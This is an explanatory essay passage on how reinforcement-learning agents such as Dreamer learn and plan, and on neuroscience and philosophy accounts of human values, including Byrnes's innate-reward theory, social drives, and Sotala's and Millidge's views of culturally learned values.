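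When Dreamer acts in the real game, its actor chooses each move from the current state, without imagining what might follow. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, calls this approach background planning and contrasts it with PlaNet, a predecessor of Dreamer that planned when it had to act. In the terms used here, Dreamer acts on cached learning, but it was trained on computed values. Priestley and Akam proposed a similar arrangement to explain dopamine ramps.

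### Diamonds

Hafner and colleagues tested Dreamer on more than 150 tasks in eight domains, including Atari games, three-dimensional mazes and simulated robots. They used the same settings throughout, whereas researchers usually have to adjust an algorithm for each new kind of task. Dreamer did better in every domain than PPO, a standard algorithm that learns without a world model, and it matched or beat most specialized algorithms. One exception was EfficientZero, which held the record on Atari games when play was limited to two hours. EfficientZero searches through possible futures while it plays, but it also differs from Dreamer in other ways, which makes the two difficult to compare.

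Dreamer is best known for learning to find diamonds in Minecraft without human examples. A player first has to collect wood, make a series of tools, mine and smelt iron, and then dig deep underground, which takes experienced people about 20 minutes. In each game, the designers gave Dreamer one point the first time it obtained each of twelve items, from a log to a diamond. They also subtracted 0.01 points for each heart of health it lost and added 0.01 for each it recovered.

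Every Dreamer agent trained on the task found at least one diamond within 100 million steps, and none of the rival algorithms tested found any. But *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the same paper, reports that by the end of training Dreamer found a diamond in only 0.4% of games. Its average score was 9.1 points, against 7.1 for the best rival, so it usually got most of the way to a diamond. *TransDreamerV3* (2025) suggests that Dreamer may lack the long-term memory the task requires.

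Dreamer's success also depended on the designers making blocks break faster, because an agent pressing keys at random would almost never hold a button down for the hundreds of steps that breaking a block normally takes.

### Dreamer 4

The next version, Dreamer 4, learned from 2,541 hours of recorded human play and did not play the game itself until the final test (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025, *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*). It first learned to predict the video, then to imitate the players and to predict reward from labels marking events such as mining iron. Finally, it practised in imagined futures, using the same formula for returns as before.

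The world model is larger and uses a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. A person playing inside the model's predictions instead of the real game completed 14 of 16 tasks, compared with five in the best earlier model. However, the new model's memory covers less than ten seconds, and items the player is carrying sometimes change for no reason.

Dreamer 4 found diamonds in 0.7% of a thousand hour-long games. It found none when it had only learned to imitate players and had not yet practiced in imagination. Imagined practice also raised the rate of making an iron pickaxe from 17% to 29%. These figures are not directly comparable with those for Dreamer's third version, which played shorter games with simpler controls.

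Two design choices help keep the agent's goals from distorting its predictions, a form of wishful thinking that people are less well protected against. The network can use the current task to choose actions and predict reward, but not to predict what will happen next. Hafner and colleagues also trained the world model on ordinary stretches of play, because training it only on successful ones would have made its predictions too optimistic.

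However, the designers supplied more of the agent's goals than before. In the test, they gave Dreamer 4 a fixed list of tasks to complete in order, starting with chopping ten logs.

Other researchers still use the third version for comparison. For example, *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (July 2026) described it as representative of agents that learn this way.

### How far ahead to imagine

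Minecraft runs at 20 steps a second, so Dreamer's 15 imagined steps cover three quarters of a second. The third version's discount factor is 0.997 per step, so if reward came at a steady rate, less than 5% of a state's value would come from the imagined period, and the critic would have to estimate the rest.

An agent that could accurately imagine its whole future would not need a critic, because it could apply the reward function to each imagined state and add up the discounted results. At the other extreme, an agent that imagines nothing has to rely on the critic to summarize everything that might follow, including its own future actions. Because value depends on those actions, an iron pickaxe is worth less to an agent that doesn't yet know how to find diamonds.

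In the dinner example, a short horizon misleads the agent. If it stops imagining when it sits down to eat, it uses the critic's old estimate of 10 in place of the dinner and values going shopping at 7.1. The world model could have predicted the poor dinner if the agent had imagined one more step.

Errors can accumulate as the agent imagines further ahead, because each prediction builds on the last. Hafner and colleagues saw this in long videos generated by Dreamer 4's world model, and changed how the network makes its predictions to reduce it. The best horizon therefore depends on whether the world model or the critic is less reliable. Someone deciding whether to have another drink can imagine tomorrow's headache quite well, but someone choosing a career has to stop imagining long before retirement and rely on a general sense that, say, medicine is a good life. That sense plays the role of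 the critic, and the person may not be able to say which future rewards it stands for. A critic that has to summarize so much of the future may even come to contain a world model of its own.

The discount factor limits Dreamer too. A reward one minute away counts for less than 3% of its full size, so a diamond 20 minutes away adds practically nothing to the value of chopping the first tree. The points for planks, sticks and pickaxes lead the agent towards the diamond. Dreamer chops wood mainly because its designers made the early steps rewarding in themselves, whereas a person who wanted a diamond would chop wood to get it.

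### When the reward changes

*Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) describes a counterpart of the food devaluation test for artificial agents, called local change adaptation. An agent first learns to reach the better of two targets. The reward at that target then falls below the reward at the other, but the agent experiences the change only in a small zone around the target it had learned to reach. An ideal planner would then head for the other target from almost anywhere.

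*The LoCA Regret* (2020) found that MuZero, an agent that plans with a learned model, adapted much better than a simple agent that learns cached values, but still fell well short of the ideal. *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2022) modified the test for Dreamer's second version, using a simulated arm that reaches for targets. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023) showed that this version could adapt if it discarded old experiences from places it had recently revisited. Dreamer learns to predict reward from stored experience, so old records of a target's high reward would otherwise conflict with new ones. These results may not hold for later versions of Dreamer.

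### Would Dreamer go to the salt lever?

Even in that test, the agent experiences the new reward before it has to adapt, unlike the rats at the salt lever.

Dreamer's standard tasks don't include anything quite like salt appetite. In Minecraft, the agent can see how hungry its character is, but it gets no reward for eating, so hunger matters only through its effects on health and survival. Robot movement tasks and Atari games involve even fewer bodily needs.

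But suppose that Dreamer lived in the rats' chamber and could observe its own sodium level. The designers' rule gives −5 for the salt solution when sodium is normal and +5 when it is low. Sodium stays normal throughout training, so the agent learns to predict −5 for salt and can't learn that the reward depends on sodium. When the level first drops, the reward predictor has to extrapolate, and it would probably still predict something close to −5. Every imagined future that contains salt would still look bad, so the actor would avoid the lever. One real taste while sodium is low would bring +5 and start to correct the prediction, but the rats didn't need that taste.

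Training the agent at many different sodium levels could solve the problem, but then the test would no longer involve a new need. Byrnes raised a similar doubt about the rats.

It would be better to apply the designers' rule directly to imagined states. The world model would predict the taste of salt and the agent's sodium level, and the rule would return +5 the first time. Keramati and Gutkin's rule, which rewards any fall in drive, could do this for many needs at once. Some artificial agents already get their reward from a simulated body. In *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024), agents get reward by bringing their internal state closer to a set point, though they learn with PPO and have no world model like Dreamer's. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) also proposes tying reward directly to an agent's internal states. Giving Dreamer such a body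 would not solve the salt lever problem if the agent still had to guess its reward from past examples.

Applying the rule also requires identifying taste and sodium in the agent's learned states, whose codes have no fixed meaning before training. Dreamer's designers could solve this problem by turning each imagined state back into observations and applying the rule to those. A brain would need some equivalent, and Byrnes suggests learned predictors of bodily signals.

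Even with the right rule, Dreamer might not go to the lever immediately, because its actor doesn't look ahead and would first have to practise in imagination. The rats had a night between the injections and the test, and a modified Dreamer could use that time to practise, but only if it imagined the lever together with its new lack of sodium. But Dreamer starts its imagined futures from stored experiences, and its sodium would have been normal in every stored experience of the lever.

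## Byrnes's proposal: innate reward steering a brain that learns

Dreamer would probably fail at the salt lever because it predicts reward from past examples. Steven Byrnes thinks the brain avoids this problem because innate circuits evaluate each thought as it occurs. He has developed this theory in blog posts since 2022 and keeps revising it. He warns that it is his current view, not a consensus among neuroscientists.

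The theory divides the brain into two parts. The Learning Subsystem makes up more than 90% of the human brain by volume and includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. The genome provides its learning rules and general layout but none of its knowledge, so the subsystem's output is nearly random at first. The Steering Subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem, and the genome specifies most of what it does. For example, when the body runs short of food, the Steering Subsystem produces a feeling of hunger, starts rewarding the cortex for finding food, slows growth and dulls pain.

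Each part needs its own way of processing the senses. A dark shape growing quickly overhead may be a bird diving at a mouse, and the mouse has to run the first time it sees one. Its visual cortex can recognise such shapes only after learning to, so Byrnes thinks mice also have an innate detector in the brainstem. On this view, squirrels and people can learn in much the same way and still end up with different desires, because different things trigger their innate rewards.

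Byrnes thinks that even the earliest vertebrates had both parts, and that neither part is an agent with its own goals. His theory therefore differs from the discredited idea that a modern mammalian brain sits on top of an old reptilian one, though the two may sound similar.

An essay in the magazine Asterisk gives evidence for the broad division. In 2023, Fei Chen and colleagues reported that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. This would make sense if evolution had put most of its detailed instructions there. Fruit flies also have about 20 kinds of dopamine neurons, which send signals to different compartments of the fly's learning centre, so a brain can have many separate teaching signals. These findings are consistent with the theory but don't test it closely. Regions that control breathing, sleep and body temperature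 might need many cell types anyway. The essay's writer is also sympathetic to the theory and proposed in 2016 that evolution built many specialised training signals into the brain.

### Following one thought

Suppose a woman on a sofa thinks of getting up and eating the candy in a kitchen cabinet. In Byrnes's theory, her cortex acts as a Thought Generator, which combines a world model with the part of an agent that chooses actions. It can produce this thought because the thought fits what she knows. If she knew the cabinet was empty, she could still picture candy there, but she couldn't make herself expect to find it.

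Hundreds or thousands of predictors then assess the thought. Byrnes calls them Thought Assessors and places most of them in the striatum and amygdala. Each learns to predict a particular innate signal, such as a sweet taste, goosebumps or tears. They can respond to imagined events as well as real ones, so a person who cries at the sight of kittens shivering in the rain may be able to cry on purpose by picturing them.

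One of these predictors is the critic, which guesses the thought's overall valence. Byrnes describes it as adding up the good and bad associations of everything in the thought:

V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + …

Here each x is how strongly a concept is active in the thought, and each w is the value that the critic has learned to give that concept. Suppose that eating candy has a weight of 5 and standing up while tired has a weight of −2. If she expects to have the candy in a moment, both concepts are fully active, and the valence is 5 − 2 = 3. If she remembers that someone has locked the cabinet, she becomes less sure of getting the candy, and the activity of that concept might fall to 0.3. The valence is now 1.5 − 2 = −0.5. (The numbers are only for illustration.)

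The formula for value in the first section had separate terms for probability and delay. Here the world model accounts for both through how strongly it activates the idea of eating candy, so the critic doesn't need any information about locks.

The predictions then reach the Steering Subsystem, which also receives information about hunger, pain and other bodily states. It sets the actual valence. Often it just copies the critic's guess, but it can also override it. Byrnes suspects that it usually does something in between:

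actual valence = (1 − k)V + ku

where u is the valence that the innate circuits work out for themselves and k, between 0 and 1, is how much weight they give it. At the salt lever, the rat's critic might guess −5 from past squirts, while the innate circuits respond with +5 to a prediction of salt in a body that lacks sodium. If k is 0.8, the actual valence is 0.2 × (−5) + 0.8 × 5 = 3, so the rat approaches.

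If the actual valence is high, the thought stays and can start to control the woman's muscles. If it is low, the thought fades and another replaces it, perhaps about staying on the sofa. Byrnes thinks people make many choices by comparing thoughts one after another, as when someone decides to go to the gym and then thinks of a café. He cites recordings which suggest that rats at a fork in a maze imagine each route in turn. Those recordings support the idea that animals consider options in sequence, but not the claim that innate circuits choose between them.

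Finally, the predictors learn from what happens. If the woman eats the candy and it turns out to be salty liquorice, the sweetness predictor will give a lower prediction next time. The critic also corrects its estimate, using a rule much like temporal-difference learning.

### Freedom as predicted reward

The candy example involves a simple innate reward. Seth Herd, who has built computational models of the dopamine system, extends the idea to much more abstract values in *Human preferences as RL critic values* (2023). He suggests that a person's values, in the everyday sense, may be almost the same thing as value in the technical sense used in reinforcement learning (RL). If someone says they value freedom, their concept of freedom triggers the critic, which predicts reward and causes a release of dopamine.

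On this hypothesis, values and ordinary subgoals lie on a continuum. The critic in a programmer's brain might give some value to breaking a problem into pieces, because doing so has often led to something good.

Herd acknowledges that most of the strong evidence comes from animals predicting rewards a few seconds away. He also cites brain scans of people that show similar activity for money and social rewards, and a study in which monkeys' dopamine neurons responded to early information about how much water they would get, even though knowing this didn't change the amount. These results suggest that dopamine responds to more than food and drink, but nobody has shown that the thought of freedom works the same way.

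An obvious difficulty with the hypothesis is that if thinking about freedom were rewarding in itself, people could sit at home and think about it all day. Herd replies that a critic could learn to distinguish merely imagining freedom from making a plan likely to bring it about. A commenter raised the related problem that most people don't want heroin, even though it would produce a large reward.

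Herd considers his view consistent with Byrnes's, apart from some terminology. But in his account, dopamine responses depend on recent experience, which makes it harder to treat a person's values as estimates of a fixed quantity. For example, four food pellets produce a smaller response in an animal that has recently received ten than in one that has never received more than four. Herd concludes that people don't maximise any single quantity, and that what they pursue depends partly on their history.

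Storing the value of freedom in a critic doesn't explain how freedom came to be valuable. Byrnes asks why a person on hunger strike cares about freedom rather than ironing the wrinkles out of banknotes. They might answer that freedom leads to something else, but then we can ask why they care about that. Byrnes thinks the chain of reasons has to end in something that simply feels good or bad, and that this feeling must come from an innate drive. On his view, the desire to eat and the desire for freedom both come from innate drives, although the hunger striker identifies only with the desire for freedom.

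That argument is a good reason to think the chain ends in something innate, but it doesn't show what. Hull would have said it ends in needs like food and warmth. Byrnes thinks people also have innate social drives, and he has to explain how these could work.

### Concepts that the genome cannot find

Suppose Jun tells you that Xiu thinks you are cute. You may feel a rush of pleasure, even though you only saw and heard Jun talking. If the pleasure comes from an innate social drive, some innate circuit must respond to the news. But your ideas of Jun, Xiu and being cute are patterns of activity that your cortex learned, and nothing labels those patterns for the hypothalamus. Byrnes calls this the symbol grounding problem.

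Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that this limits which values the genome can specify directly. Even researchers who can inspect all of a trained artificial network find it hard to locate the neurons that represent a tree. The genome would have to do something similar to build a circuit that detects thoughts of death and makes people afraid. It would have to do so before the brain had learned anything, and for concepts that may end up in different neurons in different people. A detector for the smell of food is much easier to specify because it can use signals from the nose. If Turner is right, the genome has to specify something simpler that usually leads people to learn to value friendship or justice, rather than specifying those values directly.

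Jan Kulveit objected that evolution did not have to start from nothing when it built brains that learn. Simpler animals already had systems for finding food, choosing mates and keeping their bodies stable, and those systems contained goals and a crude model of the world. Kulveit suggested that evolution kept these older systems and connected the newer ones to them through a few important variables, many of which describe the state of the body. The newer systems could then learn what a restaurant is while an older one continued to represent the need for food.

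Turner thought this was probably right, and it made him less certain of his own argument. He considered it possible, though not likely, that our ancestors evolved a way to detect food in their simpler world models and that we inherited it. But he didn't see how bodily variables would make it much easier to specify love for one's family. He also thought such love might be less of a problem to begin with, since relatives are usually close enough for a child to see and hear.

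Kulveit's objection is serious for anyone who thinks the learned world model is entirely cut off from innate knowledge, but less so for Byrnes, whose predictors also connect learned concepts to older circuits through bodily signals. Kulveit and Byrnes mainly differ over how much the older circuits already represent, and neither account requires the genome to contain a concept of justice.

### Reading another person's feelings

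In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Byrnes explains how simple innate circuits might come to respond to friends, starting with the example of spiders. When an innate detector in the brainstem responds to something small that skitters, it makes the heart beat faster and draws attention to the thing. A learned predictor then connects this reaction to whatever the person is thinking about. Without the shift in attention, someone who was daydreaming about Taylor Swift when a spider appeared might learn to fear Taylor Swift. After enough learning, a person may feel jittery when someone just mentions a spider in the basement.

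People also have innate reactions to human faces, voices and ways of walking. Byrnes proposes that all of these switch on a signal in the Steering Subsystem that means, roughly, "thinking of another person". As with spiders, learned predictors can later switch the signal on when nobody is there.

The signal would also briefly turn attention away from the person's own bodily feelings. Suppose you see your boss, Zoe, who seems stressed. For a fraction of a second, the part of your cortex that normally represents how you feel can represent how she seems to feel. A predictor that learned from your own stress now detects hers. Because the signal for another person is on, the innate circuits can treat the stress as Zoe's.

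You may also find Zoe stressful because she enjoys ordering you about. Byrnes attributes that reaction to a second predictor, which learned from what happens to you when she appears. The brain can then keep the two kinds of stress separate.

If this is how it works, social instincts can respond directly to what other people feel, but not to what they see or think. The hypothalamus has innate signals for arousal, pain and pleasure, but no innate circuit could use your inference that Zoe is looking at a saxophone.

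### Sympathy and approval

The next step turns another person's feelings into reward. Byrnes proposes that the brain keeps track of whether each person seems like a friend or an enemy, and how much is at stake in dealing with them. His proposal amounts to something like

r = a × f × p

where p is how pleased or displeased the other person seems, f is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy, and a is how strongly the encounter arouses you. If a friend is in pain, p might be −3. With f at 1 and a at 0.5, the reward is −1.5, so you want the pain to stop. If f is −1, the same pain brings a reward of 1.5, and you enjoy it.

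In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes divides the rewards from this one circuit into four kinds, depending on whom the other person is thinking about.

| | The other person is not thinking about you | The other person is thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| Friend or idol | Sympathy reward: you want them to be happy and not suffer | Approval reward: you want them to like you and be impressed by you |
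| Enemy | Schadenfreude reward: you want them to suffer | Provocation reward: you want to pick a fight with them |

Byrnes proposes that an innate circuit can lead you to value a friend's approval without measuring approval itself. The circuit responds most strongly when someone makes eye contact, turns to face you or says "hey", and at those moments the other person is usually thinking about you. If they look pleased just then, they are probably pleased with you. Over time, the critic learns to value being liked, even though the innate circuit only detects that someone seems happy.

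These rewards can also come from thought alone. You might realise an hour after a conversation that a puzzling remark was a compliment, and feel pleased then. Byrnes thinks social desires would not last without this. If spiders were unpleasant only when seen, people would soon learn to close their eyes. Similarly, if a friend's suffering were unpleasant only when you could see it, you would learn not to mind it once the friend had left the room.

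Sympathy still gives people a reason to look away, because not thinking about a suffering friend also stops the bad feeling. People may also persuade themselves that the friend is fine, or start to see the sufferer as unimportant or an enemy. Byrnes thinks approval helps prevent this, since people like to imagine that others see them as compassionate.

He gives a similar explanation of moral principles. Someone who considers the principle that nobody should suffer needlessly will find it appealing, largely because of sympathy and approval. The theory doesn't need an innate circuit for justice, because a person learns the concept and comes to value it through its connection to other people's feelings.

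### How well the evidence supports the social circuit

Byrnes is very sure about innate detectors and learned predictors, fairly confident about the momentary reading of other people's feelings, and describes the specific circuit for compassion and spite as speculative. In the comments on *Social drives 2*, he says that as far as he knows, nobody has found the neurons that distinguish friends from enemies. He expects them to be two small groups in the hypothalamus that inhibit each other, like the neurons for hunger and fullness.

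Good evidence indicates that the hypothalamus helps control social behaviour. Asterisk describes work by Catherine Dulac's laboratory, which identified circuits in mice that make isolation unpleasant and increase social contact afterwards. The essay also discusses young songbirds, whose dopamine neurons respond to how closely a note matches the song they learned from a tutor. These responses change when the bird sings to a mate. A brain can therefore produce a reward-like signal by comparing what it hears with something it has learned. That makes Byrnes's predictors more plausible, although matching a tune is different from reading another bird's feelings. The essay calls the theory "far from validated in its details".

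In a 2014 experiment, rats freed a trapped rat only if they were friendly towards it, as the formula for r would predict. But Byrnes admits that such results could have a simpler explanation. A happy rat may make a particular squeak that other rats find innately rewarding.

It is also uncertain whether people have an innate reward for approval. Researchers at the UCSB Center for Evolutionary Psychology have independently proposed that pride evolved to make people do things that others will value. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* argues that approval and disapproval have long worked as reward and punishment. Both fit Byrnes's account, but approval could be rewarding only because people have learned what it leads to. Herd, who is sympathetic to the theory, wrote that he had looked for hard evidence that social approval is innately rewarding and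 hadn't found any.

Sympathy may not need a special circuit either. Beren Millidge argues that empathy follows from the way brains learn about reward. Someone else's pain resembles your own, so a critic that has learned to assign a low value to one will also assign a low value to the other. Byrnes replies in *Against empathy-by-default* that people easily learn to feel differently about similar things, such as tofu and feta. If a friend's pain never brought you any bad reward of its own, you would soon learn the difference and stop minding. This is a strong argument against the idea that similarity alone sustains empathy, but it doesn't show that Byrnes's circuit sustains it, since a friend's pain often has other bad consequences for you.

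Readers have also pointed out cases that don't fit the theory neatly. One commenter on *Social drives 1* mentioned feeling real compassion for an injured enemy soldier, and asked why a friend's success can feel like a threat. Replying to a similar question, Byrnes said that people can switch quickly between seeing someone as a friend and as an enemy, depending on what they're paying attention to. This may be true, but it makes the theory harder to test, because if we can only tell which way f points from how the person feels, the formula will fit almost any reaction.

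Byrnes thinks that people who feel sympathy strongly often don't feel a strong desire for approval, and vice versa, even though one circuit produces both. He suggests that some people react only to direct attention, and so mainly learn to want approval. Many autistic people, on his account, react strongly to others from a distance but find eye contact overwhelming and avoid it, so they mainly learn sympathy. An experiment could test this by measuring people's arousal both from a distance and under direct attention, and checking whether it predicts which is stronger in them, sympathy or the desire for approval.

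Approval also doesn't easily explain why people punish those who break harmless rules, such as rules about clothes. Punishing someone for wearing the wrong trousers earns approval only if others already see punishment as a sign of good taste, and it isn't clear how that started. Byrnes replied that it may have begun with ordinary conflicts. People get angry with those who make their lives worse, and everyone learns that anger at a behaviour means disliking it. A person can then impress a friend who has strong views on trousers by getting angry at someone else's trousers. Byrnes admitted that he hadn't worked out how such conflicts turn a friend into an enemy.

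The theory is still changing. In June 2026, Byrnes advised readers to skip *Valence & Liking / Admiring*, one of his older posts on social motivation, because he had withdrawn or qualified most of it.

### Wanting to be someone who wants something

People can have desires about their own desires, as when a smoker wishes she didn't want to smoke. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt called these second-order desires. Byrnes thinks one critic is enough for both kinds of desire, without a second system of values that judges the first.

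His explanation starts from the self-model. Picturing yourself lying in bed is a different thought from feeling a pillow under your head, because it includes you as one of its parts. The critic can give these thoughts different valences, as it can for any two different thoughts. A smoker may therefore find the thought of a cigarette attractive and the thought of herself as a smoker unattractive. If the thought of herself as someone who would rather go running has positive valence, she wants to be a person who wants to run.

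Thoughts about oneself often get their valence from approval. Byrnes thinks that when people picture themselves, they tend to picture how they would look to someone else, which brings pride or shame. This would explain why the hunger striker feels that the desire for freedom is truly theirs and the desire for food is an intrusion. Both desires come from innate drives, but other people would admire only the desire for freedom.

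It would also explain why the contest between them is uneven. To throw away the food in the house or promise friends not to give in, the hunger striker has to think about themselves and what they might do later. Such thoughts also bring to mind how other people would see the striker, which favours the desire for freedom. Hunger can be very strong, but it rarely leads anyone to make a clever plan to undermine their own future self-control.

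This explanation is simple, and it gives the self-model a clear role without making it the source of value. It accounts less well for people who hold to an ideal that everyone around them despises. Byrnes can reply that imagined approval is enough, and that such a person may be thinking of someone far away whom they admire. But almost any conviction could have an imagined admirer, so the explanation needs an independent way to tell whose approval a person has in mind.

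### Plans that take decades

In an exchange of comments, one reader argued that reward and the critic explain less about serious long-term planning than Byrnes thinks. The reader was working to reduce the risk of a catastrophe from AI and chose between projects by estimating how much each would help. The chain of subgoals connecting a project to that goal is too long to keep in mind at once, and the critic seems too crude to evaluate it. For example, saving a thousand lives doesn't feel a thousand times as good as saving one.

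The reader suggested that the main evaluation of plans happens in the world model, which contains beliefs about the person's own goals and estimates which plan would best achieve them. The critic might then learn to rely on these estimates because they have often been right. If so, people could pursue the goals described in their self-model, which might differ from anything that reward taught them to value.

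Byrnes replied that the world model can predict which project would reduce the risk, but can't make a lower risk attractive. Suppose that you define your goal as increasing the share of the world's shirts that have an odd number of buttons. You can reason perfectly well about how to do it, but you won't feel any urge to start. He also argued that the critic keeps learning, so a habit of thought can't keep a high value for long if no reward follows. A woman who loves jazz may put some on while she is depressed and find that it gives her no pleasure. She turns it off, and learns not to bother while she is in that mood. (John Wentworth disputes the role that Byrnes gives to reward, and treats it as evidence of what people value.)

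Byrnes thinks approval rewards people immediately for pursuing a long-term plan, though its other rewards may be decades away. Someone saving for a car can proudly tell friends about the plan long before buying the car. Byrnes thinks people rarely start a long plan if the first step earns no approval, and that others tend to distrust those who do. His example is earning to give, in which someone takes a highly paid job to donate the money to charity. He says many people assume that anyone who claims to be doing this is lying.

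The reader agreed that imagined approval probably kept him motivated, but said it didn't determine which project he chose. The two positions are compatible up to a point. Suppose a woman admires a doctor who works to prevent malaria, and so comes to want to prevent it too. She then has to choose between paying for bed nets and vaccine research. The doctor would approve of either, so she has to decide based on what she believes about nets and vaccines.

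Byrnes's point about constant correction is also weaker here than in the jazz example. The woman who puts on a record finds out within a minute that she isn't enjoying it. If the other woman chooses vaccine research and it fails twenty years later, she may never hear about the children who would have lived if she had bought nets. Innate reward will correct her mistake only if she learns of it and imagines what the doctor would think.

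## Values acquired from culture and caregivers

The woman who wants to prevent malaria got that aim from a doctor she admired. If she had admired a monk or a general, she might have a very different aim. Byrnes's theory offers a reason why admiring someone makes their aims attractive, but it focuses on the innate rewards behind this and much less on what people learn from one another. Three other accounts focus on that learning.

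### Concepts with feelings attached

In *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, Kaj Sotala (2016) looks for a definition of human values that a machine could use to learn them. Economists define a preference as whatever determines which option a person picks, given the state of the person and the world. This lets them predict choices without knowing the reasons behind them, but Sotala thinks preferences are a poor definition of values because they leave out those reasons.

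One problem with treating values as preferences is inner conflict. In a test called "Less Is More", a child points at one of two trays of treats and receives the other one. Three-year-olds often point at the tray with five treats and so get two, even though they understand the rule. Anyone who inferred their preferences from their choices would conclude that they wanted fewer treats. The same problem arises when an addict takes a drug while wishing he didn't want it. Preferences also don't show whether a person likes what they choose or only "wants" it in Berridge's sense, and they don't explain how values change.

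Preferences also don't show how to extend old values to new circumstances. American law once gave landowners control of everything above their land, without limit. After aeroplanes arrived, Congress made the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision in 1946. Sotala suggests that this seemed reasonable because landowners lost little and air travel became possible. But a bare preference for unlimited ownership doesn't include what the owners cared about, so it can't be used to tell whether a plane overhead threatens those things.

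Sotala instead defines values as mental representations that encode the brain's value function by carrying affect, a pleasant or unpleasant feeling that varies with the context. The idea starts from the fact that every learner must decide which situations to treat as alike. If several situations lead to the same reward, it is efficient to form one concept that covers them and attach a value to it. Over time, a person comes to value the concept for its own sake.

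He finds some support for this in an agent that DeepMind trained to play Atari games. When it played Space Invaders, its internal representations of two screens were close together if the screens had similar values, even if they looked different. Other evidence concerns feelings. In an American survey, people's feelings about nuclear power predicted whether they supported it, independently of their general worldview. Feelings also spread as stored values do. For example, someone who turns down trips to the zoo for fear of snakes may become anxious about any situation in which a friend might suggest the zoo. These findings fit the definition, but they don't show that the brain stores the value in the feeling itself.

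The definition explains part of the addict's conflict. He can have good feelings about the drug and bad feelings about being a drug user at the same time, because these are two different concepts. Byrnes's explanation of the smoker is similar. Sotala admits that this doesn't fully explain why the addict takes the drug anyway. He suggests adding separate parts of the mind that pursue short-term and long-term reward, with the short-term part sometimes winning.

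He also deliberately leaves out some motivation. The definition focuses on "liking" because things that people want but don't like seem to him closer to compulsions than to values. That is a judgement about which motives a machine ought to respect, and he calls it a preliminary conjecture. An account of what motivates people would have to include compulsions.

### How culture supplies the concepts

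To explain the influence of culture, Sotala cites the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who argues that moral judgements are usually quick feelings and that the reasons come afterwards. Haidt suggested three ways culture might shape these feelings. Children may start with the capacity for many moral intuitions and lose the ones their culture ignores, much as they lose the ability to hear speech sounds that their language doesn't use. They may pick up intuitions from friends, perhaps with the most lasting effect between the ages of 9 and 15. They may also absorb intuitions from everyday customs. Temples in Orissa, India, for example, have zones of increasing purity. Foreigners and dogs may come near the entrance, worshippers who have bathed may enter the courtyard, and only the priest may enter the inner sanctum. After years of following such rules, people may find the idea of sacredness obvious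 when they later read about it.

According to Sotala, a child has to develop concepts of purity to behave properly in a temple, and those concepts make related ones easier to learn. So culture can change what a person values by changing the concepts they use to understand the world, as well as by rewarding them.

Sotala distinguishes values that persist after the original reward is gone from instrumental values, which don't, but he doesn't explain how the first kind persists. In ordinary temporal-difference learning, a concept that no longer leads to reward gradually loses its value, and Singh and colleagues used this to argue that curiosity isn't learned. If people learn to value honesty from their parents' approval, the theory has to explain why they stay honest after leaving home.

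### Planning towards what one should do

In 2023, Beren Millidge made the more radical argument that human values are primarily linguistic concepts that people learn from their culture and that are only loosely tied to innate drives. He warned that much of the detail was speculative and almost certainly wrong in places.

Millidge's argument begins with basic needs. Hunger and cold produce strong rewards and penalties, from which people learn habits that have worked before. He calls these habits "shards", a term from a theory by Quintin Pope and Alex Turner. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from CHAI, a research centre at Berkeley, gives the example of someone whose reward system responds to a friend's smile. The thoughts that led to the smile, such as the idea of telling a joke, become more likely in similar company.

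Millidge argues that innate reward gives people much less guidance once they are warm and fed. To decide what to do then, they rely on their world model, which has learned to predict what people do and say. People constantly talk about right and wrong, parents teach values explicitly, and everyone uses values to judge others. A child who is only trying to predict all this will end up with concepts of honesty and fairness, and with a good idea of which actions other people will call good.

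The planner can then use these predictions directly. Instead of imagining each step of a plan and adding up the rewards, it assumes that it will do what it should do and lets the world model fill in what that would be. In the notation of probability, the planner draws on

P(action | right) ∝ P(right | action) × P(action)

where P(right | action) is how likely people are to call the action right, and P(action) is how common it is in that situation. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Suppose a man finds a wallet, and his world model gives a 0.9 chance that people would call it right to return it and a 0.05 chance that they would call it right to keep it. If he thinks both actions are equally common, the formula gives returning it a probability of about 95%. If he thinks only one person in ten returns wallets, this falls to 67%. (The numbers are invented, and Millidge describes the process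 without a formula.) Reward appears nowhere in the calculation, but custom appears twice, since it affects both what people call right and what they usually do.

Prediction alone doesn't explain why the man acts on the answer. He could also predict what a Viking would have thought right and feel no urge to do it. Byrnes made the same point with his example of shirts and buttons. Millidge's explanation is that reward gets attached to the value concepts. People get approval for showing their group's values and disapproval for violating them, and words like "right" and "good" already have pleasant associations. The cortex can also send signals to the regions that compute reward, so it can partly determine the rewards it later learns from. These additions make the account more convincing, but they give innate reward a larger role than the talk of loose ties suggests.

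### When one belief makes another attractive

In Millidge's account, the brain represents each concept as a point in a space with many dimensions, where related concepts are close together. A learned predictor of reward assigns a value to each point, and nearby points get similar values. So if a person's world model moves two concepts closer together, some of the value of one passes to the other.

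For example, suppose that the space has two dimensions and the predictor computes value by multiplying the first coordinate by 5 and ignoring the second. A policy the person already supports is at (1, 0), so its value is 5. An unrelated policy at (0, 1) has a value of 0. If the person keeps hearing the two together, the second policy might drift to (0.6, 0.8). Its value would then be 3, even though it has never led to anything good and nobody has argued for it.

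Millidge thinks this is how propaganda works, and why people's opinions on logically unrelated issues tend to correlate. Byrnes's reply to him about tofu and feta also applies here, since experience can teach people to value similar things differently. Political opinions may be harder to correct through experience, since a person can hold a view about foreign trade for decades without feeling its effects. Millidge similarly writes that these errors depend on rewards being rare and corrections slow.

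The account also gives reasons for some familiar inconsistencies. People may be unsure what they want from life because they have learned several incompatible ideas of it from their culture. They may keep judging things by the rules of an ideology they have given up, because they still have the habit of thinking that way.

### Status and words

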